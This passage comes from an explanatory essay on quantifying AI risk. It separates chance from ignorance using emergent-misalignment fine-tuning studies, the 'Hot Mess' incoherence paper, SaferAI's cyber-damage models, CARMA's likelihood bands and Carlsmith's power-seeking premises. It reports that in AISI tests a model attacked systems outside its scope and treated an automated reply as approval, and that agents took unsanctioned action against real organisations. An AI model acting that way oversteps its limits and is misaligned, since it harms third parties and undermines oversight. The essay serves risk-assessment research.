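The accident also shows a danger outside the pA × pB bound, which covers only failures to act. A second channel gives the system another way to act when it shouldn't, and engineers have to assess that risk separately.

A claim of perfection also applies only to a stated operating environment. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on the method, explains why even a small change of use can invalidate evidence from past operation. Software has many points where a slightly different input leads to completely different behavior. In the shutdown example, a reactor that never reached 341 degrees could run for decades without revealing the fault, but after a small increase in operating temperature, the program might fail in the next emergency.

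A large AI model is complex, and its users give it tasks that its developers never anticipated. Unlike a conventional program, it can also fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same prompt. An assessor could not credibly claim that such a model will never fail in its environment. A claim that it lacks a particular harmful disposition is narrower, but the assessor would still have to specify the disposition and find evidence that covers untested situations.

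## Whether a trained model is misaligned

The analyst at the invented company has a 10% credence that its AI model is misaligned. The model's parameters, or weights, stop changing when training ends, and every copy the company runs has the same weights. Whether those weights make the model misaligned is therefore already settled. The analyst is uncertain in the same way as an assessor who doesn't know whether a finished program contains a fault.

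This argument works only if someone has defined misalignment beforehand. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of that time. If Transformers later did severe harm, the same system would count as misaligned under a definition based on consequences. The end of training therefore does not settle whether a model is misaligned under that definition.

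Großmann recommends judging a system against a target fixed in advance. By that standard, a misaligned system may happen to do no harm, and an aligned one may do harm by accident. But he doubts that human values are stable and uniform enough to supply such a target. An analyst can avoid much of that difficulty by asking a narrower question, such as whether a model tends to attack computer systems that its instructions put off limits.

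### Having a disposition and acting on it

A misaligned model doesn't have to misbehave constantly. In the invented example, it has a 20% chance of causing an incident each month, and we can divide that figure too. Say there is a 40% chance that a month brings a situation that could trigger the disposition, and a 50% chance that a misaligned model then acts on it. The chance of an incident in the first month is still 2%:

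0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 2%

The 40% depends on the customers and their tasks. If the company moved into network security and triggering situations became twice as common, the risk would double to 4% without any change in the model's weights.

The 50% is there because a language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities determined by the weights and the prompt. The same prompt can lead to a harmful action on one run and a harmless one on the next. But the weights fix how often the model acts harmfully in a given situation, so if the true rate is 90% instead of 50%, it is 90% for every copy.

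| Input | What would change it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has the disposition | Further training | Epistemic |
| Whether a triggering situation arises this month | Different customers or tasks | Aleatory, if the analyst knows how often such situations arise |
| How often a misaligned model acts in such a situation | Further training | Epistemic |
| Whether it acts this time | Another run | Aleatory, once the rate is given |

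It isn't always clear when a model counts as having a disposition. Few people would say it has one if it misbehaved in only one in a billion triggering situations. In such cases the analyst can skip the yes-or-no question and spread credence over the possible rates of misbehavior. The company's analyst has in effect put 90% credence on a rate of zero and 10% on a rate of 50%.

### Would another training run turn out the same?

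Before the company trains its next model, the weights don't exist, so the model has no disposition yet. The analyst can treat the outcome as a draw from all the runs the company's method could produce, as Littlewood and Rushby imagined a population of programs. How much of the outcome is due to chance depends on the training process.

A number called the random seed determines arbitrary choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Training is path-dependent if these choices affect the model's resulting disposition. If only the method and the data matter, runs with different seeds all produce the same disposition, so whether the models are misaligned is one unknown fact for all of them.

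A company that trains five models by the same method has good reason to care. Without path dependence, either all five are misaligned or none are, so a 10% credence in misalignment gives a 10% chance that at least one is. If the seed decides everything, each run is a separate draw:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

An analyst who gives equal credence to these two extremes would put the chance at about 25%. The extremes also differ if the first model is misaligned and has to be retrained. Training again with a new seed would produce an aligned model 90% of the time when the seed decides everything, and never when the seed doesn't matter.

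Some evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow flaw makes it misbehave much more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training (fine-tuning) on insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each. Another AI model scored the models' completions of 240 unfinished sentences from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the version trained on insecure code scored. The remaining models showed no significant effect with either seed.

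| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Seven of the 24 combinations of model and seed gave a significant effect. In four of those seven (57%), the same model also gave a significant effect with the other seed. Among the 17 combinations without a significant effect, the other seed gave one in only three (18%). The result with one seed is therefore evidence about the result with the other, as with tosses of the bent coin, but doesn't determine it.

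Counting significant results probably exaggerates the role of the seed. Llama-3.1-70B's scores fell with both seeds, and the smaller drop may have missed significance because of noise in the test. But the second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seed made no difference, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five only about one time in 16, so the seed may have had some influence.

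The seed also seems to affect when misalignment appears. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a measurable effect came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped at step 24 would have had a measurably misaligned model with the second seed but not the first.

Other experiments suggest that the data matter more. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) plots three seeds for each fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. Training on bad advice in several fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the corresponding good advice did not. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes trying different learning schedules to find runs that learned a narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. The researchers found no strong example. They could also predict alignment scores from the model's internal activity before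 the narrow training began, so part of the outcome was already determined.

Even minor features of the data can have large effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports what first looked like a change in alignment and attributes it largely to the lengths of the responses in the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a measured rate also depends on the model and the training setup. Its benchmark applies a single procedure to eight open models and 13 datasets so that the results are comparable.

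On this evidence, an analyst should treat most of the uncertainty before training as shared by all runs of a method, and attribute a smaller part to the random seed. The evidence is indirect, because researchers in these experiments briefly fine-tuned finished models on data they chose. Training a new model from scratch involves far more data and many more steps at which runs could diverge.

A credence about misalignment also has to be about a particular version of the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. Whether a model is misaligned may therefore change when the company updates it.

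### Consistent failures and scattered ones

People who worry about misalignment usually picture a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Advanced models might instead fail mostly through scattered mistakes that serve no goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which description fits better.

They gave one trained model the same task at least 30 times and compared its answers with the correct one. Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The researchers then calculated what share of the error came from scatter:

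error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A model scores 0 if it makes the same errors every time, and 1 if none of its errors are consistent.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions about AI safety. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

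In all these settings, errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were more scattered, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

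In another experiment, o4-mini answered each science question 320 times, and the answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Repetition can therefore average out chance errors, but not an error that every run shares.

If most harmful failures were scattered, an analyst could treat the next failure as chance, given the situation and the model's failure rate, but that rate would still be an unknown constant. The repeated runs all used the same trained model, so the results do not show whether a different training seed would produce a model that behaves differently.

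The measure can mislead when the harmful act is rare. Let 1 stand for a harmful act and 0 for a harmless one, which is the target. If a model commits the act in a share p of its runs, the average squared error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives:

error-incoherence = 1 − p

A model that did harm in 1 run in 100 would score 99%, whether it made random slips or had a lasting disposition that it rarely acted on.

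The result also depends on how the failures are spread over situations. If a model does harm in 30% of runs in every situation, it scores 70%. If it always does harm in 30% of situations and never in the rest, it scores zero. An analyst who knew the situation could predict the second model's outcome exactly, and only which situations arise would be left to chance.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post, makes a related objection to the definition of incoherence. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

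The post also disputes the evidence about model size. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, their errors became more consistent on four of five groups of questions. The small models trained to imitate a search program failed because they lacked the ability, which has little to do with misaligned goals. The post adds that the paper's assumptions practically exclude models that deliberately deceive people. Such a model could answer every test question correctly, so its hidden goal would add nothing to bias or variance.

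One of the paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, replied that the critic had confused the overall error rate with the share of error that comes from variance. He argued that developers work hard to reduce the error rate but put no meaningful pressure on that share. This is a fair defense of the research question, but a risk analyst needs to know how often harmful failures happen, which the share of error from variance doesn't measure.

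Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks had well-specified training goals. They worry that if developers trained models toward a badly chosen goal, bias would come to dominate as the models improved. The paper gives good reason to expect scattered errors in long tasks, but much less reason to lower the 10% credence that a model has a harmful disposition.

### A measured rate belongs to its test

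In September 2026, AISI reported how often OpenAI's models attacked targets outside the scope of a simulated security test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

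These figures are frequencies across AISI's simulated runs. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. It named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. In some runs Astra asked for permission, received an automated reply to use its best judgment, and treated that as approval, though a human supervisor might have refused.

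The wording of the task also matters. AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, varied 12 features of the test environment, six strategic and six not. Across 23 models and 11 environments, the two groups had about equally strong effects on unsanctioned behavior. Details with no strategic importance can therefore change the measured rate considerably.

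The measured rate of misalignment can also change with the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original experiment with insecure code, the rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterward because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In OpenAI's own tests, the two models ranked in the opposite order from AISI's. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in browsing and workplace settings. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behavior in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, while Sol received 73. These counts appear in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket.

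Astra thus misbehaved 4.6 times as often as Sol in one set of situations and about half as often in another. Both results can be correct. The rate in deployment is an average over the kinds of situation that arise there:

rate in deployment = sum of (share of situations of each kind) × (rate in that kind)

If every deployed task resembled either one test or the other, Astra would misbehave more often overall than Sol when more than about 1 task in 320 resembled AISI's test, and Sol would misbehave more often when fewer did. This assumes that Sol also ran 54,218 tasks and that a flag is as bad as an attack, which is surely too simple. Which model is riskier could therefore depend on the mix of tasks, which neither test measures.

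Researchers also find such behavior by looking for it, so AISI acknowledges that its prevalence "in the wild" remains unclear. AISI adds that innocent explanations often fit, such as conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. However, its *Incident Report* describes AI agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a cyber test. AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. This shows that such behavior can occur outside a simulation, but how often it occurs can't be estimated without a count of comparable runs.

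The simulated attacks largely settle one part of the misalignment input, whether Astra will ever attack targets outside its instructions, though only for the simulated conditions. The other part, how often Astra would do so for a particular company, remains unknown. The absence of attacks by GPT-5.5 is less conclusive, because even 50 runs without an attack would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, close to Sol's.

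### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

Researchers can reduce their ignorance about a future model before anyone trains it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattering the user. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, and by more than harmless training would.

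The researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure. Every question had one misaligned option, and each model answered it 20 times.

Leading AI models were poor forecasters when simply asked for a probability. The researchers' system instead has an AI model read samples of the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly the data would push a model toward misbehavior. A simple statistical formula combines those ratings with how often that misbehavior has followed training in other cases and how often the target model already chose the misaligned option.

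The researchers held back some datasets and the five most capable models, then tested the system on them. Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it didn't, the system assigned the higher probability to the case with the failure about 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the leading models scored between 48% and 65%.

We can also express the gain as a reduction in squared error, the measure used earlier for forecasts of the bent coin. About 22% of the test cases produced the failure. Someone who knew only that share, and forecast 22% every time, would have an average squared error of:

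0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172

The system's error was 0.134, which is 22% lower. Reading the data could remove that part of the uncertainty, so it was ignorance. An analyst who treated every training run as a random draw with a 22% probability would have mistaken that ignorance for chance.

Good information was not enough to produce good calibration. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four ingredients without the formula, it ranked cases almost as well, at 78.5%, but its squared error was 0.206, which is worse than always forecasting 22%.

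The results may not carry over to the full training of an advanced model. Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on sets of about 1,000 examples. They had planted flaws in many of them, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than accidental ones. Multiple-choice answers are also only a stand-in for behavior. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, misalignment on the multiple-choice questions usually fell, but the benefit in longer conversations with GPT-4.1 was within the margin of error.

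The remaining squared error, 0.134, combines any effect of the seed with patterns in the data that the system missed. Researchers could begin to separate the two by training the same model on the same data many times with different seeds. If the failure emerged in every run or in none, the remaining uncertainty about that model and dataset would be ignorance. If it emerged in only some runs, part of the uncertainty would be chance until training finished.

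## How published models classify their inputs

Modelers may publish a best guess and a range for an input without saying whether the range expresses chance or ignorance. Readers then have to infer which it expresses from the question the modelers asked and how they used the answers. The same range can mean different things in two models, and sometimes in two parts of one model.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

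Each of SaferAI's nine models combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method of attack. The attackers range from hobbyists who send fraudulent emails to elite government teams that spy on other states. Two pairs of models each compare similar attacks on a small target and a large one, because Murray and colleagues wanted to see whether AI would let attackers go after larger targets.

All nine models have the same four kinds of input: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers first used incident reports and past cases to estimate these inputs for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. They then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI model of a certain ability. To define that ability, they ranked the tasks in a security benchmark by difficulty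 and had estimators imagine an AI model that solves a particular task more than nine times in ten but mostly fails at anything harder.

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. In the models, each tactic either works or fails, and the attack fails if any necessary tactic fails. Estimators judge how likely each tactic is to work assuming the previous one worked, which can prevent the error of multiplying success rates averaged over skilled and unskilled attackers.

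Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Murray and colleagues instructed the simulated experts to estimate average success across attempts that vary in the attacker's skill and the target's defenses. The range should express confidence in that average, "not reflecting variance within a population". The human experts' ranges have the same meaning.

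Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution to each probability. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that can lean to either side. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage in dollars, they use a related curve called a PERT distribution, which runs from a lowest to a highest possible value. Its average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In each run of the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert expects 100 successful attacks a year at $1 million each, and another expects 400 at $4 million each. The total is either $100 million or $1.6 billion, with an average of $850 million. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each input, it would mix the two experts' answers half the time, and the average would fall to $625 million. Keeping each expert's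 answers together accounts for the fact that someone who is pessimistic about one input may be pessimistic about others.

A benchmark result is also an input. Murray and colleagues can fix it at a known score or spread it over several scores. They explain that a spread could express uncertainty about what an AI model can do, or that attackers use several models with different abilities. The first kind of spread represents ignorance and the second represents a frequency. Suppose attackers would do $10 million of expected damage with a weak model and $40 million with a strong one. If they all use the same model and the analyst has no idea which kind it is, expected damage is either $10 million or $40 million. If half the attacks involve each model, the analyst knows that expected damage is $25 million. Drawing a score at random in every run is suitable only when the spread represents ignorance.

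The researchers leave out one further input by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities, since recent reports show that determined people can get around safeguards. A later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gains this access. That probability would need two labels because it depends on whether a reliable way around the safeguards exists, which is a fact about the system, and on which attackers find it, which varies from case to case.

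### What the experts answered

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each input and each level of AI ability, an expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the percentage chance that the range contained the true value. The ransomware model has ten inputs and five levels of ability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of answers. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters and privately revised their estimates.

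The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. Someone who disagrees with equally informed colleagues arguably should be less certain. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but it was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another. Equally wide ranges from different experts therefore probably don't indicate the same degree of doubt. The check can't show who was right, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

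Murray and colleagues also tested their estimates for the world without AI by changing three of the twelve probabilities in one model, rewriting the reasons to match, and warning an expert reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three, and each time his comments pointed back toward the original. For running the attacker's code, they had raised the best guess from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. The result is mildly encouraging for the best guesses, though the test used only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors. It is less encouraging for the ranges, since he proposed 40% to 80% where the original was 20% to 90%.

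The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by no more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps affected the total, and in some comparisons the human experts' estimate of how much AI would multiply the damage was more than ten times the simulated experts'. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI, so their totals may be systematically too low.

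The best AI available in 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which cover ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a change in the shape of the ranges. The original ranges often had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

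An invented example shows how large that effect can be. Suppose the average damage per attack without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $19.5 million. The PERT average is $4 million. With AI, an estimator raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $2.5 million, so the average is $1.3 million. Expected damage per attack falls by about two thirds, although the estimator thinks AI makes the typical attack worse. A range that expresses only ignorance can therefore determine whether a model shows AI increasing or reducing harm.

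The human experts' distribution for total damage had the opposite shape. With AI, more than three quarters of the experts' combined credence was on values below the mean, because a small credence in very high values pulled the mean up. The researchers advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions.

They also describe several limits, of which three bear directly on classification.

**Tail risk.** If a few attacks cause most of the damage, the average depends on events that most experts have never seen. An expert who estimates the average correctly has already allowed for such events. But the researchers doubt that people can do this by intuition, so they expect their method to underestimate the total. They recommend modeling extreme losses separately.

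The models treat related inputs as independent. They don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although better odds should attract more people. They also represent ignorance with a separate draw for each step, which allows an expert's errors to cancel out. But an expert who overrates companies' defenses at one step has probably overrated them at the others.

**Under-elicitation.** Every model uses the benchmark results without adjustment, so an elicitation gap would make all the estimates that depend on them too low at the same time. Murray and colleagues call this a "massive common cause" and expect that a probability assigned to it would outweigh every other parameter.

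To include under-elicitation correctly, the computer would have to draw it once per run for all nine models. Suppose each model gives $100 million of expected damage, and the analyst has a 20% credence that poor elicitation has halved every figure. The true total then has a 20% chance of being $1.8 billion instead of $900 million. If the computer drew the error separately for each model, it would affect all nine in only about one run in two million.

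### One loop or two

Murray and colleagues run their Monte Carlo simulation as a single loop. On each pass, the computer draws a value for every average in the model and calculates the expected damage per year, without simulating which attacks succeed. "All randomness reflects epistemic uncertainty about parameters," they write, "not run-to-run outcome variability." They considered adding a second loop to simulate chance, but left it out to keep the first version simple.

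A single loop of this kind omits the chance variation in losses from year to year, as the invented company's misuse branch shows. The analyst knows that there are 20 attempts a year, that 1% succeed and that each success does $50 million of harm. Because all three inputs are known, the loop has nothing to draw, and every pass returns the same expected loss of $10 million.

The resulting range has no width, but a range around the expected loss is not a forecast of any particular year's loss. The company will never lose the expected $10 million in a year, because losses come in steps of $50 million. The loss is zero in 82% of years, $50 million in 16%, and $100 million or more in nearly 2%.

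Now suppose the analyst doesn't know the success rate, and considers 0.2% and 1.8% equally likely. A two-loop simulation separates this ignorance from chance:

1. In the outer loop, the computer draws a success rate.
2. In the inner loop, it keeps that rate fixed and simulates many years, drawing the number of successful attacks in each.
3. It records how often the yearly loss exceeded various amounts, then returns to the outer loop for a new rate.

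| Result | If 0.2% of attempts succeed | If 1.8% succeed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $2 million | $18 million | $10 million |
| Chance of no loss | 96% | 70% | 83% |
| Chance of losing at least $50 million | 4% | 30% | 17% |
| Chance of losing at least $100 million | 0.08% | 5% | 2.6% |

A single loop over the success rate produces only the first row. The two-loop simulation produces the whole table, which shows chance down each column and ignorance across each row. Each success rate gives its own curve of possible losses, and together these form the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. An insurer interested only in next year could draw a rate and then a single year's result on each pass. This simpler method would give the right-hand column but would not show how much of the risk comes from not knowing the rate.

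Murray and colleagues hope their models will support two kinds of claim. The first is that we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which a single loop can support. The second, in their abstract, is a percentage probability that annual damage will exceed a given amount, which depends on chance as well as ignorance. In the company's original example, where the analyst knows every input, the expected loss certainly exceeds $9 million, but next year's loss has only an 18% chance of doing so. Elsewhere they describe their simulation as capturing "the large natural variation of risk outcomes", which a single loop over averages can't capture.

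These models don't always need a second loop to include chance. One quantity they estimate is the probability of at least one successful attack in a year. If successes follow a Poisson process, the computer can calculate this probability on each pass from the expected number of successes, using the same formula that gave 18% for the company.

The missing loop matters more in some scenarios than in others. Ransomware gangs attack small businesses so often that luck largely averages out over a year. Successful sabotage of a large power plant is much rarer, so a year's damage could be far from the average even if the analyst knew the average exactly.

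Even when attacks are frequent, annual damage can vary widely if their sizes differ enough. If a hundred attacks succeed each year, and each has a 99% chance of costing $1 million and a 1% chance of costing $1 billion, expected damage is about $1.1 billion a year. But in 37% of years, no attack costs $1 billion and the damage is $100 million, less than a tenth of the expected figure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a certain loss to an expected loss. Modeling the tails separately, as they suggest, would help estimate that probability.

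Two-loop results are also easy to misread. In the example, the chance of losing at least $50 million is the same every year, and it is given as "4% to 30%" because the analyst doesn't know which figure is right. A reader might wrongly think that the risk is 4% in some years and 30% in others. A reader might also attach the wrong probability to the worst outer result combined with the worst inner one. If 1.8% of attempts succeed, a loss of at least $100 million has a 5% chance, but the analyst is only 50% confident of that rate, so the joint probability of the high rate and a loss that large is about 2.6%.

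Running the simulation also doesn't check whether the analyst has put an input in the right loop. The company's model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and, if it is, a 20% chance of an incident each month, or a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Misalignment belongs in the outer loop, where 90% of draws have no incidents and the other 10% have incidents in almost every year. If the analyst puts it in the inner loop, the simulation redraws it each year, and every outer draw shows incidents in about 9% of years. The average is the same, but the results describe a model whose disposition changes at random from year to year.

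### CARMA's likelihood bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), covers a much wider range of harms in less detail. The researchers argue that a rough answer to the right question is often more useful than an exact answer to the wrong one. They adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world and areas of possible impact. For each, they describe how harm could arise, then rate its severity and likelihood.

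Assessors choose from six levels of severity and nine bands of likelihood, which is the probability that harm of a particular severity occurs within a stated period. The highest band covers probabilities from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1, and the lowest covers anything below 1 in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because exact probabilities would imply a precision that nobody has.

A band's width is the same for every assessor and scenario, so it doesn't show how unsure a particular assessor is. The bands also don't separate chance from ignorance. Suppose one scenario depends on an accident that happens in 5% of years, and another depends on a flaw that would certainly cause harm, with a 5% credence that the system has it. Both scenarios get the same likelihood level. Assessors must record their assumptions, doubts and evidence, which may range from theoretical argument to measured frequencies.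 A reader could often tell from those notes, though not from the summary, whether a likelihood reflects chance or ignorance.

The formula that multiplies the probabilities of capability, misuse and harm comes from this framework. Murray and colleagues say that CARMA's researchers suggest applying it, but in the original, Wisakanto and colleagues offer it only as a simplified example of how to break a scenario into steps.

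They add that assessors should consider how the steps depend on one another and how often opportunities arise during the period. This matters because a finished system either has the capability or doesn't, while misuse and harm can happen many times.

Suppose an assessor has a 30% credence that the capability exists. If it does, people will certainly misuse it, and each misuse has an independent 10% chance of causing harm. With one misuse, the formula gives 30% × 100% × 10%, or 3%. With 20 misuses, the chance of harm at least once is:

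0.30 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 26%

An assessor who forgot to count the opportunities would still report 3%. One who treated the 3% as a separate risk on each of the 20 occasions would get 46%, because the calculation would treat the capability's existence as a new chance event each time. The correct answer cannot exceed 30%, however many people try.

The labels also affect how assessors should combine scenarios. CARMA's workbook converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and reports the highest level in each group so that minor risks don't dilute serious ones. Suppose ten scenarios of equal severity each have a 5% probability. If one unknown capability would cause all ten, and none can happen without it, the chance that at least one happens is 5%, and the highest rating describes the group well. If the ten are independent accidents, the chance is about 40%,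 but the reported level is the same.

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that engineers' usual failure rates are sufficient for advanced AI. Developers can change a system by retraining it, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered, so they describe its ways of failing as changing over time. An assessor can still treat a capability as an unknown constant, but only for a particular, unmodified version of the system.

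When members of an assessment team disagree, they compare their reasons and then keep the highest estimate that still seems well justified. This helps prevent the team from overlooking a danger, but the result is neither an average credence nor an estimated frequency. An analyst who multiplied several such ratings together would compound the caution built into each one.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

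The inputs to Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) are all credences rather than frequencies. Carlsmith, a philosopher, asks how likely it is that AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divides the question into six premises and gives his credence in each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Credence |
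|---|---|
| Building AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with very damaging results | 65% |
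| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six credences gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In a long chain, small increases can produce a change that large. Raising each of the first five credences by about 15% of its value would double the product.

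Humanity will reach 2070 only once, so Carlsmith's 5% is not the frequency of catastrophe across comparable worlds. Carlsmith is therefore right to write all six factors as credences, but they may still express different kinds of uncertainty.

The third premise is largely about how hard it is to build safe systems of this kind, a technical fact that does not depend much on luck and would affect every developer. The fifth depends on how governments, companies and AI systems act over several decades, and nobody has yet decided much of what they will do. The sixth is partly a judgment about value, and no experiment could settle it completely. A credence can express someone's confidence in each of these premises, but research could reduce uncertainty about the third far more than about the others.

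The fourth premise implicitly involves a frequency. It requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power in damaging ways, so its probability depends on how many systems people deploy and how alike those systems are. A person could have a high credence in the premise while believing very few systems would behave this way.

Someone could put a range around each of the six credences and run a Monte Carlo simulation, as SaferAI does. The output would look much like SaferAI's, but the ranges would mean something different. SaferAI's ranges cover possible values of an average that exists whether or not anyone knows it. A range around Carlsmith's 40% could describe how much his opinion wavers or how much several people disagree, but there is no true percentage for it to cover.

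### Verdicts on capability thresholds

AI companies' own safety frameworks usually don't multiply any quantities together. Murray and colleagues describe them as sets of if-then rules, in which certain protections are required once a model reaches a certain level of capability. The result is a judgment in words, such as METR's that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement.

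A verdict that an AI model has "not reached" a threshold is about a fixed model, so the uncertainty behind it is epistemic. But an evaluator who is 60% sure that the model falls below the threshold can write the same verdict as one who is 99% sure. Companies could fix this by publishing a probability with each verdict, along with the test conditions.

A capability verdict also covers only one input in a risk model, leaving out how many people would misuse the capability, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Murray and colleagues object that a company measuring only capability can't know how much its protections reduce the risk. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, by contrast, is a frequency with a stated population, so a regulator can compare an estimated failure rate with it directly.

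### The labels compared

The last column of the table classifies each input by what repeats, whether one outcome bears on the next, and whether a study could settle the matter. "Both" means that the input is epistemic in its unknown average and aleatory in how individual cases turn out.

| Model | Input | How the modelers treat it | Label it seems to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Number of attackers and attempts | Epistemic: a range for an average | Both |
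| Murray and colleagues | Success at each step | Epistemic: a range for an average over attempts | Both |
| Murray and colleagues | Damage per successful attack | Epistemic: a range for an average | Both, with extreme losses modeled separately |
| Murray and colleagues | Benchmark result | A fixed score, or a spread with either of two meanings | Epistemic for one model's ability; a frequency for a known mix of models |
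| Murray and colleagues | Attackers' access to the AI model | Assumed to be complete | Both |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Capability exists | A probability, with no separate label | Epistemic, for a stated version and test |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Misuse and resulting harm | Probabilities, with no separate label | Both, with a count of opportunities |
| Carlsmith | Difficulty of building safe systems | Credence | Epistemic |
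| Carlsmith | Power-seeking grows until humanity loses power | Credence | A credence about a single future, part ignorance and part chance |
| Carlsmith | Losing power is an existential catastrophe | Credence | Partly a value judgment, which neither label fits |
| Company frameworks | Model has reached a threshold | A verdict in words | Epistemic, stated as a credence |

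## Pooling risk over many deployments

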